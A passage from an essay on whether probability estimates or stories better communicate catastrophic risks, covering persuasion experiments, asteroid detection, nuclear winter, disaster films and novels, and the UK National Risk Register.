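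In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a seven-word scale running from "remote" to "almost certain". Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used words, and the difference among the public was 11%. Participants who used percentages also gave more extreme answers. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points from 50% with numbers and 19 points with words. This overconfidence accounted for the difference in accuracy. Among the more accurate half of participants, accuracy did not differ significantly between numbers and words.

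Part of the gap may come from how the researchers converted words into numbers for scoring. The gap shrank to 6% among officials and 4% among the public with a conversion based on what people usually mean by the words.

The advantage of words would disappear for existential risk. On this scale, "remote" covers 0 to 14%. The tournament's two median estimates for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, both fall in this range, as does the 0.03% threshold at which the $100 billion prevention programme breaks even. An official who heard only that the danger was "remote" could not tell whether the programme was worth its cost.

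People can learn to use numbers better. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales of probability words from evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence.

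### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Beard and colleagues suspected that researchers hide their uncertainty because admitting it makes them seem less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

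On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with the single number, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. Readers trusted the report's writers equally with or without the range, but slightly less with the verbal warning.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, so −0.5 means that average trust fell by half the typical spread between readers.

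| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range around a central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The pattern also held in a national sample for migration statistics, a more contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 visitors to the BBC News website answered questions about a live article. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. The participants had volunteered and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might have reacted differently. Across all the experiments, no way of stating uncertainty significantly increased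 trust compared with leaving it out.

This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who estimate catastrophic risks, but their ranges are far wider. The top of the first unemployment range is only 10% above the bottom, and the widest range in the experiments spans a factor of about 13. Barrett and colleagues' range for accidental nuclear war spans a factor of 7,000. The experiments also concerned present and past facts, which somebody could in principle establish, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

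In the third experiment, a range with a central figure did not significantly reduce trust, but a range on its own did. Researchers might therefore do better to give a best guess along with the range. However, journalists may then report only the best guess, as Rowe and Beard found they tend to do.

### When statistics persuade and when stories do

Persuasion researchers have compared statistics and stories for decades, mostly in messages about health. In a typical experiment, they tell some people what share of cancer deaths smoking causes and tell others about one smoker who has lung cancer. They then measure what participants believe and feel about smoking and whether they intend to stop.

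Reading or watching a story can shift people's beliefs and attitudes toward its message. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies of this effect. The correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with its message was 0.17 for beliefs, across 37 studies with 7,376 people, and 0.19 for attitudes. Exposure therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs.

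Statistics and stories work about equally well on average. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) combined 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference, expressed as a correlation, was 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045), which gives no basis for choosing between a report and a novel.

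Averages can hide opposite effects, however, and several researchers have looked for the conditions in which each kind of message works better. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics in health campaigns had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They suggest that beliefs depend more on reasoning and intentions more on feeling.

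In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that whether stories or statistics were more persuasive depended on emotional engagement. Stories about individuals were more persuasive when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally, and statistics were more persuasive when it was mild, had nothing to do with health or affected other people. This is probably because people who feel strongly about something examine the argument less closely, and so don't notice that one case is weak evidence.

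Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus add the idea of psychological distance in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials*. People think concretely about things near to them in time or place, and abstractly about remote things. In their experiments, personal stories became more persuasive relative to statistics as the issue came closer.

These findings favour stories about extinction because it is the most severe threat and would kill the reader, but they also favour statistics because most people regard it as remote and abstract. Christiano's remark in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room made the danger seem much closer than an estimate for 2100 does. If the research on distance applies, an audience that accepted the remark would respond more readily to a story.

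The smoker with lung cancer is a real case, and so is at least slight evidence that smoking is dangerous, whereas a scenario in which AI kills everyone describes something that has not happened. Readers may give the scenario less weight for that reason, or they may respond to it as they would to a true story. Studies of personal testimonials cannot show which. Research on environmental messages is somewhat closer, since many environmental dangers also lie in the future. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories significantly raised both perceived risk and people's intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk.

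Rules based on these averages may not hold for a particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to tell a story. The options differed little in persuasiveness on average, and even under conditions where one was expected to work better, it did not do so dependably. A campaigner who chooses a story because extinction is a severe threat is making a reasonable guess, but should test it.

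Most of these experiments measure effects within minutes, so they may miss one of the main advantages of stories, which is that their effects last longer. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that stories come to mind more easily than statistics. In the experiments behind this claim, by the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, a statistic's effect on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while a story's effect faded by only 32%. If the two start out equally persuasive, the story will have about two and a half times as much effect the next day. This difference could matter a great deal to officials, who often make decisions months after reading a report.

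Readers who are given a story and a number may not use both. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* describes experiments in which people judged whether vitamin B-12 injections worked. A story about a failed treatment led them to discount the statistics, while adding a success story made no difference. If a report opens with a frightening scenario and then gives it a probability of 0.4%, readers may remember the scenario and ignore how unlikely it is.

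The choice between numbers and stories can also affect how audiences see the communicator. According to *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, people who tell stories come across as warmer and people who cite statistics as more competent. A field that wants scientific credibility therefore has a reason to publish numbers even where stories would persuade the public just as well.

### Skynet and the limited stock of worry

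Some critics object to stories about extinction precisely because they influence people. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare dangers to endangered animals. People care far more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both may need protection. In their view, Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, attracts concern as the tiger does, while climate change is closer to the mole-rat.

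They argue first that people's worry can rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. A scientific paper showing that a fungus had begun to infect mammals would be a good reason to worry more about fungal pandemics, but the television series *The Last of Us*, in which such a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, is not. Their second point is that people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry", so extra concern about Skynet leaves less for climate change.

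Agar and Vilaça present no data for either step. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate they cannot show that people worry about it too much. They allow that a film about climate change with no evidence in it could still do good if people had been less worried than they should have been. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could defend the *Terminator* films in the same way.

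They are open to stories. They want "imagination insurance", an effort to collect possible catastrophes from as many kinds of people as possible before anyone ranks them, and they complain that Hollywood has taught the whole world to imagine the same few disasters. Their argument is close to Currie's case for searching widely, and it would hold even if the finite pool of worry turned out not to exist.

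The idea of a finite pool predicts that people who hear more about one danger will care less about others. A version of this prediction is common in debates about AI. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this prediction in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain.

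Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks, compared with reading nothing.

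| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible in both studies that asked about it this way. If worrying more about one risk meant worrying less about others, the other rows should be negative, but five of the six figures are positive. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance, and it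 did not recur in the larger third study. A small distraction effect remains possible, but the evidence is mostly against it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments test only some of what critics fear. A person can rate every danger on a list highly, because raising one rating doesn't require lowering another. But front pages have limited space and ministers have limited time, so stories about extinction could still crowd out other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi also compared different dangers from AI, whereas Agar and Vilaça worry mainly about climate change.

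A British study by Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) comes closer to addressing that second concern. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first months of Covid-19. If people have a limited stock of worry, an event as serious as the pandemic should have reduced their concern about climate change. That concern barely fell, and participants still considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. This was not an experiment, and other events between the two surveys may have kept concern high. Still, if the pandemic did not displace people's other worries, a film about killer robots seems unlikely to do so.

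### Comparing a probability of extinction with a story about it

Hoes and Gilardi's results show that short texts about existential risk change what people think, but they don't show whether a number or a story has more effect. None of their groups read about the same danger both as a probability and as a story.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They want to mobilise the public and argue that warnings of extinction have not done so, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take immediate harms more seriously, and with the research on distance. However, the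 study compares messages on different subjects, and a message about losing a job may succeed because of its subject, whether it contains a statistic or a story.

A direct test would compare numbers and stories about the same risk. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, a story in which it happens, both, or neither. They could then ask for a probability and how much the government should spend, and repeat the questions a month later. They should ask for the probability both as odds and as a percentage, because the format greatly changed the public's answers in FRI's experiment.

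Such a test would need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. A difference of 0.1 would require nearly 1,600 people per group. The average difference between statistics and stories in Xu's review corresponds to about 0.03, which would require more than 15,000. Hoes and Gilardi's largest study had 4,800 people in four groups, enough to detect a difference of about 0.11.

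The samples of officials are much smaller. The 199 who judged only the hostage rescue were split into two groups of about 100, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. They were also rating a fictional mission after reading a page of text, with no budget to defend and no colleagues to persuade. Outside the experiment, a minister who reads a risk assessment discusses it with advisers, and a film such as *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas, lasts two hours and gives its audience something to talk about the next day. Few governments have even a few hundred people who decide how much to spend on preventing global catastrophes. Experiments can help explain how such people might react, but finding out what has influenced them requires studying decisions they actually made.

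## Historical cases in which numbers or stories changed policy

### The search for large asteroids

In July 1981, NASA brought astronomers, engineers and military experts to Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss whether comets and asteroids endangered civilisation. They estimated how often large objects hit the Earth and considered using nuclear explosives to destroy one. NASA never released their report. Chapman, a participant, wrote in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that this was mainly because the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it.

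The estimates changed little over the next decade, but Congress became interested. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to plan a faster search, and in 1992 a group chaired by the astronomer David Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. The survey would use six new telescopes to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years. The telescopes would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

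The group had a strong case. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, explains that an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens once or twice in a million years. If it happens once and kills a third of humanity, each person's risk of dying this way is

1/1,000,000 × 1/3 ≈ 1 in 3 million per year,

which is roughly comparable to the risk from earthquakes or severe storms. Morrison concedes that an average like this means little to most people, since in almost every year nobody dies. But a survey can replace the average with something more useful. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path many decades ahead, so once they have found it they can usually say whether it will hit.

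NASA printed few copies of the 1992 report and issued no press release. The official in charge thought the asteroid search would compete with the basic research he favoured. Many people found the subject funny, and Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb, made matters worse by proposing to practise with a nuclear explosive on a real asteroid.

In July 1994 the fragments of a broken comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Congress asked for a new plan before the last fragment had struck. Shoemaker's committee produced a cheaper one, at about $60 million over ten years. NASA sent it to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against going ahead, and Congress held no hearings. The scientists got very little despite having a sound estimate, a costed plan and a spectacular demonstration.

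NASA's 1997 strategic plan adopted the target of finding 90% of the asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years, but the agency added little money. On 11 March 1998, the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. Other astronomers ruled this out within a day. In May the House held hearings at which members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and in July NASA announced an office for near-Earth objects. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, opened that summer.

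NASA had already adopted the target, so the films cannot explain it, though they often get the credit. Breaking Defense, for example, links them to the hearings and to a doubling of NASA's search budget, from $1.5 million to $3 million. But a NASA panel was discussing a larger search in March, and Chapman attributes the hearings to that month's false alarm. The films may have made the money easier to obtain, and they certainly helped to make the danger familiar, since only a quarter of the public had heard of it in early 1993.

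The search succeeded, though three years late. In testimony published by the Southwest Research Institute, Chapman told Congress in 1998 that astronomers had charted about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids wider than 1 km, or 12%. The total later turned out to be nearer 1,100, so they had already found over a fifth. By 2011 they had found 93% (ECN 2011). In its early years, the survey cost NASA only about $3 million a year.

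NASA missed a similar target for smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA's inspector general reported that it had found only about 10% by 2014, even though the budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million (Stars and Stripes, 2022). By 2022 the figure was about 40%. Congress had put the target into law without ensuring the money to meet it, and Ben-Itzhak (2022) blames the shortfall mostly on a lack of funding.

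### Learning to announce a possible impact

The 1998 false alarm damaged the astronomers' reputation. Marsden had not given a probability, but his colleagues could work out from his stated distances that the chance of impact was at least 1 in 1,000. He had not asked any outside scientist to check the calculation. In 1992 he had made a similar mistake about a comet. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, thinks that astronomers looked alarmist and lost some of the trust they might one day need.

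In 1999 the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, which rates asteroids and comets from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reports that the scale originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Critics complained that this frightened people, and astronomers concluded that a rating's wording could do as much harm as a wrong number. In 2005 they changed the description to "meriting attention by astronomers", as Universe Today explains, and left the calculations unchanged.

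The new arrangements had their most serious test with asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but no threat to civilisation. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 was at first about 0.05% and passed 1% in late January. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed to issue a warning at that level. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the probability separately and compared their data before the network notified the United Nations on 29 January, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

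The asteroid also met the guidelines for planning a space mission, but the agencies responsible decided to wait until it faded from view in the spring, when they would know more and would have lost little time. The International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) agreed to send another notice if the probability of impact rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% within three days. The network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 0.004%.

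### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The European Space Agency explained during the episode that a rising probability was to be expected (ESA, 2025). Astronomers know an asteroid's future position only as a region of possible positions. The region shrinks as they observe the asteroid, and Earth takes up a larger share of the region as long as it is still inside.

Suppose the region is a thin strip, with the asteroid equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,700 km across. If L is the length of the strip in kilometres and the Earth lies within it, the chance of an impact is roughly

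P = 12,700 / L.

A strip 980,000 km long gives 1.3%, and one 410,000 km long gives 3.1%. (These lengths are chosen to match the published probabilities, and the real region was not evenly filled.) Now suppose that new observations rule out half of the 410,000 km strip. If the Earth is in the half that remains, the probability doubles to 6.2%. If it is in the other half, the probability falls to zero. Before the observations, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is

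0.5 × 6.2% + 0.5 × 0 = 3.1%.

An asteroid that will narrowly miss can therefore look more and more dangerous until shortly before astronomers rule out an impact. But a rising probability is no reason to expect a further rise, because the current figure already accounts for both a hit and a miss. If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach an impact probability of 3.1% will miss.

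Journalists repeatedly asked why the figure kept changing. One newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include several countries missing from the original, and others copied it. Borzych otherwise regards the public communication as a success, but this is NASA's judgment of its own work, and nobody seems to have measured public trust before and after. Still, no astronomer had to withdraw a claim. The 3.1% estimate was reasonable when they published it, whereas Marsden's warning had been a mistake.

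This episode is unusually clear evidence that a number caused officials to act, because they had agreed in advance what they would do at 1%. The actions were modest, mainly notices, meetings and telescope time. The thresholds also limited what officials responded to. When the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose to 4.3%, no procedure applied, because the network had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts. In March 2026, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* announced that new observations had reduced that chance to zero too.

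### Nuclear winter

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published their model of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust could lower temperatures on land to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might cause months of freezing weather. They did not estimate how likely a nuclear war was.

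On 30 October, before the journal published the findings, Sagan described them in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, and warned that humanity might become extinct. Beard and Torres say that he wanted to increase the research's effect on politicians and the public. In *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of warheads, should reduce their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

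The leaders of both superpowers heard about the research. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan compared its predictions with the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the early nineteenth century. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told him that Sagan had been "a major influence on ending proliferation". By then the two men had signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles, and the world's warhead stockpile had begun to fall from its 1986 peak.

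Gorbachev's remark is good evidence that he knew of Sagan's work and wanted to praise it, but weaker evidence that he would have kept more missiles without it. When he came to power in 1985, the Soviet economy was struggling and he had a strong interest in cutting military spending. The Chernobyl disaster a year later gave him direct experience of radioactive contamination. In Washington, the Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already supported, while Sagan thought the same findings called for deep cuts to nuclear arsenals.

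Other scientists soon found that the original model exaggerated the cooling. It treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had used a three-dimensional model, argued that the effects would be closer to autumn than winter and that the most apocalyptic conclusions were very improbable. They still expected serious damage to food supplies. Turco, Sagan and their colleagues lowered their estimates in 1990.

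The revisions made Sagan's campaign look worse. Critics accused him of presenting a preliminary result as settled because it supported disarmament. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across southern Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it rose high enough to spread widely, and Sagan later acknowledged the error. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him, which many of his supporters attributed to resentment of his fame. Two years later it gave him a medal for public service.

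His defenders could reply that the danger was too serious to wait for better models, and later research partly supports them. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to estimate that 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7–8°C on average. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after such a war, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan.

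These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would get there to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos scientists had assumed too little fuel in the cities and too weak a fire. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at several steps, from what would burn to how crops would respond. Scientists broadly agree that large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would be disastrous, but they dispute how much a particular war would put there.

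### *The Day After*

While Sagan was preparing his campaign, the television network ABC was finishing *The Day After*, a film directed by Nicholas Meyer about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Right afterwards, ABC broadcast a discussion in which Sagan talked about nuclear winter, so any effect on that night's audience could have come from the film or the discussion.

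Reagan had watched a tape of the film on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In a less often quoted part of the entry, he wrote that he could not tell whether it would help opponents of nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

Surveys of the audience found much less change than either supporters or opponents of the film had expected. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no shift in opinion on nuclear issues. Most people already believed that a nuclear war would be terrible, so the film had little room to persuade them. The surveys would also have missed any changes of opinion before the first interviews, which some people may have had during the weeks of publicity leading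 up to the broadcast.

The case for a large effect therefore rests mainly on Reagan. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple discovering how much they had in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that his approach to the Soviet Union changed in these months, partly because of the film. Reagan later negotiated with Gorbachev and signed the missile treaty in 1987.

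Several other events could have had the same effect. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. That autumn Reagan received a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and he later wrote that it described events like those in the film. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, and he later learned that some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack. He also faced an election in 1984.

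Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His secretary of state, George Shultz, was urging more contact with Moscow by early 1983. The film did not interrupt the arms build-up either. The first new American missiles reached West Germany within days of the broadcast, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. The diary is reliable evidence that the film upset Reagan. The film may have strengthened a conviction he already held, and the briefing may have affected him more because he had seen the film, but nobody can separate these influences.

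Nicholas Meyer, who directed the 1983 ABC film *The Day After*, had little scientific reputation to lose. Conservatives called the film propaganda, while ABC told viewers that a real attack would probably be worse. A story later spread that Reagan had sent Meyer a telegram crediting the film with a part in his summit with Gorbachev, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth. People who want to believe that a film changed history may repeat such a story without checking it.

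### *The Cobra Event*

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a terrorist in New York releases a genetically engineered virus that makes its victims attack their own bodies. Preston was already well known for *The Hot Zone*, a nonfiction book about Ebola, and he had interviewed weapons scientists and government officials for the novel.

President Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*. The *New York Times* reported in August 1998 that it had alarmed him so much that he asked intelligence experts whether the biological attack it describes was possible. In April 1998 he met a group of outside scientists to discuss the threat, and in May he announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines. He then asked Congress for about $294 million in extra spending. In January 1999 he proposed nearly $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological attacks in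 the next budget.

Officials had many other reasons to worry by the time Preston's novel came out. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also tried to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted in the same year that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had told American officials how large that programme had been. Clinton had already signed a directive on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction in 1995, and Congress had passed a law in 1996 to train cities for such attacks.

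The novel's most plausible effect was to make the president ask questions, which gave officials and scientists who already wanted more spending a chance to answer them. This was real influence, because a president's attention is scarce, but the novel does not deserve credit for the whole increase in spending.

Critics objected that officials were setting priorities based on frightening scenarios rather than evidence about what terrorists could do. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin had failed. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that nobody had carried out a sound national assessment of the threat and recommended that the government do one. The public health researchers Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel warned that year that preparing for bioterrorism could distort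 public health priorities and draw resources from more common diseases.

Some of the spending proved useful. The national stockpile supplied antibiotics in 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people. That does not show that Clinton spent the right amount or chose the right measures. The FBI concluded that the attacker was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, which supports the critics' further worry that expanding such research can create danger.

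Preston's standing seems to have risen. In April 1998 he testified on biological weapons at a Senate hearing, which few novelists are asked to do. He had not published a probability that he would have to defend. If the novel exaggerated the danger, it drew money away from other things the government might have bought.

### The failures that people forget

Scientists and storytellers ran different risks in these four cases. Marsden and Sagan were attacked when their warnings proved wrong or overstated, but nobody could refute Meyer's film or Preston's novel in the same way. The astronomers who followed 2024 YR4 published an impact probability that later fell almost to zero, yet their reputations did not suffer, partly because they had agreed beforehand who would check the estimate and what response each level of risk would require. Sagan had no such procedure, and he was calling for a change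 in superpower strategy, which would have made enemies however carefully he announced his results.

The stakes also differed enormously. An early asteroid search cost about $3 million a year, and no powerful group stood to lose much from it. Nuclear winter and *The Day After* concerned the most important military policies of two superpowers, where a single study or film competed with far more pressures on policy. The asteroid survey's clear success therefore does not show that estimates in general have more influence than stories.

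A more serious difficulty is that people remember these cases because policy changed afterwards. Suppose four catastrophe stories have changed policy. If writers produced eight such stories, half succeeded, but if they produced 400, only 1% did. A historian who knows only about the four successes cannot tell which success rate is right. The problem is probably worse for estimates, since a forgotten report leaves less trace than a forgotten film.

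Both numbers and stories about asteroid impacts have sometimes failed to change policy. In the late 1960s students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, but Chapman says their study "led nowhere". The estimates of 1981, 1992 and 1995 also failed, though they were much like those behind the successful survey. Several novels about impacts appeared in the 1970s, followed by the film *Meteor* in 1979, but no search programme resulted. A heavily promoted television series, *Asteroid*, flopped in 1997.

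A film about nuclear war similarly failed to change policy. In 1984 the BBC broadcast *Threads*, which portrayed a nuclear attack on Sheffield and the nuclear winter that followed. Many viewers found it more harrowing than *The Day After*, but the British government went ahead with its new Trident missiles. The film may have affected viewers in ways that didn't show up in policy, but nobody cites it as a turning point in British defence policy.

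The 1995 asteroid plan failed even though it was cheaper than its predecessor and followed a week of worldwide headlines, so a ready proposal and public attention were not enough. In 1998, by contrast, a false alarm, interested members of Congress and an existing NASA target came together within a few months. Chance played a large part in that, and researchers who try to repeat it with a better report or a better story may be unlucky.

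To learn how often either approach works, historians would have to choose their cases without knowing the outcomes. They could list every official estimate of a catastrophic risk from one decade, and every popular film or novel about one, and then look for effects on budgets and laws. They would also need to check for similar changes in policy on dangers that had received neither an estimate nor a story. Histories of influential films and reports rarely include such a comparison group, which is routine in persuasion experiments.

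## What governments and AI companies use when they assess catastrophic risk

Governments and AI companies have to assess catastrophic risks although researchers still disagree about how to do it, and most combine several of the disputed methods. British officials write a scenario for each danger and then estimate its probability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, measures how its models behave in tests and states its conclusion in words such as "low".

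### Britain's reasonable worst cases

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It is meant for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. The register covers 95 risks, from floods to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

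For each risk, officials start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance of this happening within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because such threats change faster. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, explains that departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance as a percentage, which they convert to a score from 1 to 5. They also score the impact from 1 to 5.

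If a scenario has probability p in each five-year period, its probability over a century is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. The likelihood scores then translate as follows:

| Score | Chance within five years | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 4–18% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 18–64% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 64–99.7% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 99.7% |

Each boundary is five times the one below it, so officials only need to get the probability roughly right. They give a score of 4 to a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill, which is equivalent to a probability of 1% to 6% a year. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which would put them at the bottom of this range.

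The likelihood scale is too coarse for most arguments about extinction. The forecasting tournament's two median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, come to just under 0.2% and about 0.02% per five years, so both would score 1. Barrett and colleagues' range for accidental nuclear war, 0.001% to 7% a year, would cover every score from 1 to 5. The impact scale has a similar limit. Its top score is 5, which officials gave this year to a failure of the drinking water supply, so an event that killed everyone in Britain would get the same score.

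Setting aside highly unlikely extremes also removes most existential risks before scoring starts. This can matter even to a planner who cares only about the next few years. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 200,000 people in Britain and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 30 million. The first accounts for 20,000 expected deaths and the second for 30,000. Officials who planned only for the first would leave out more than half of the expected deaths.

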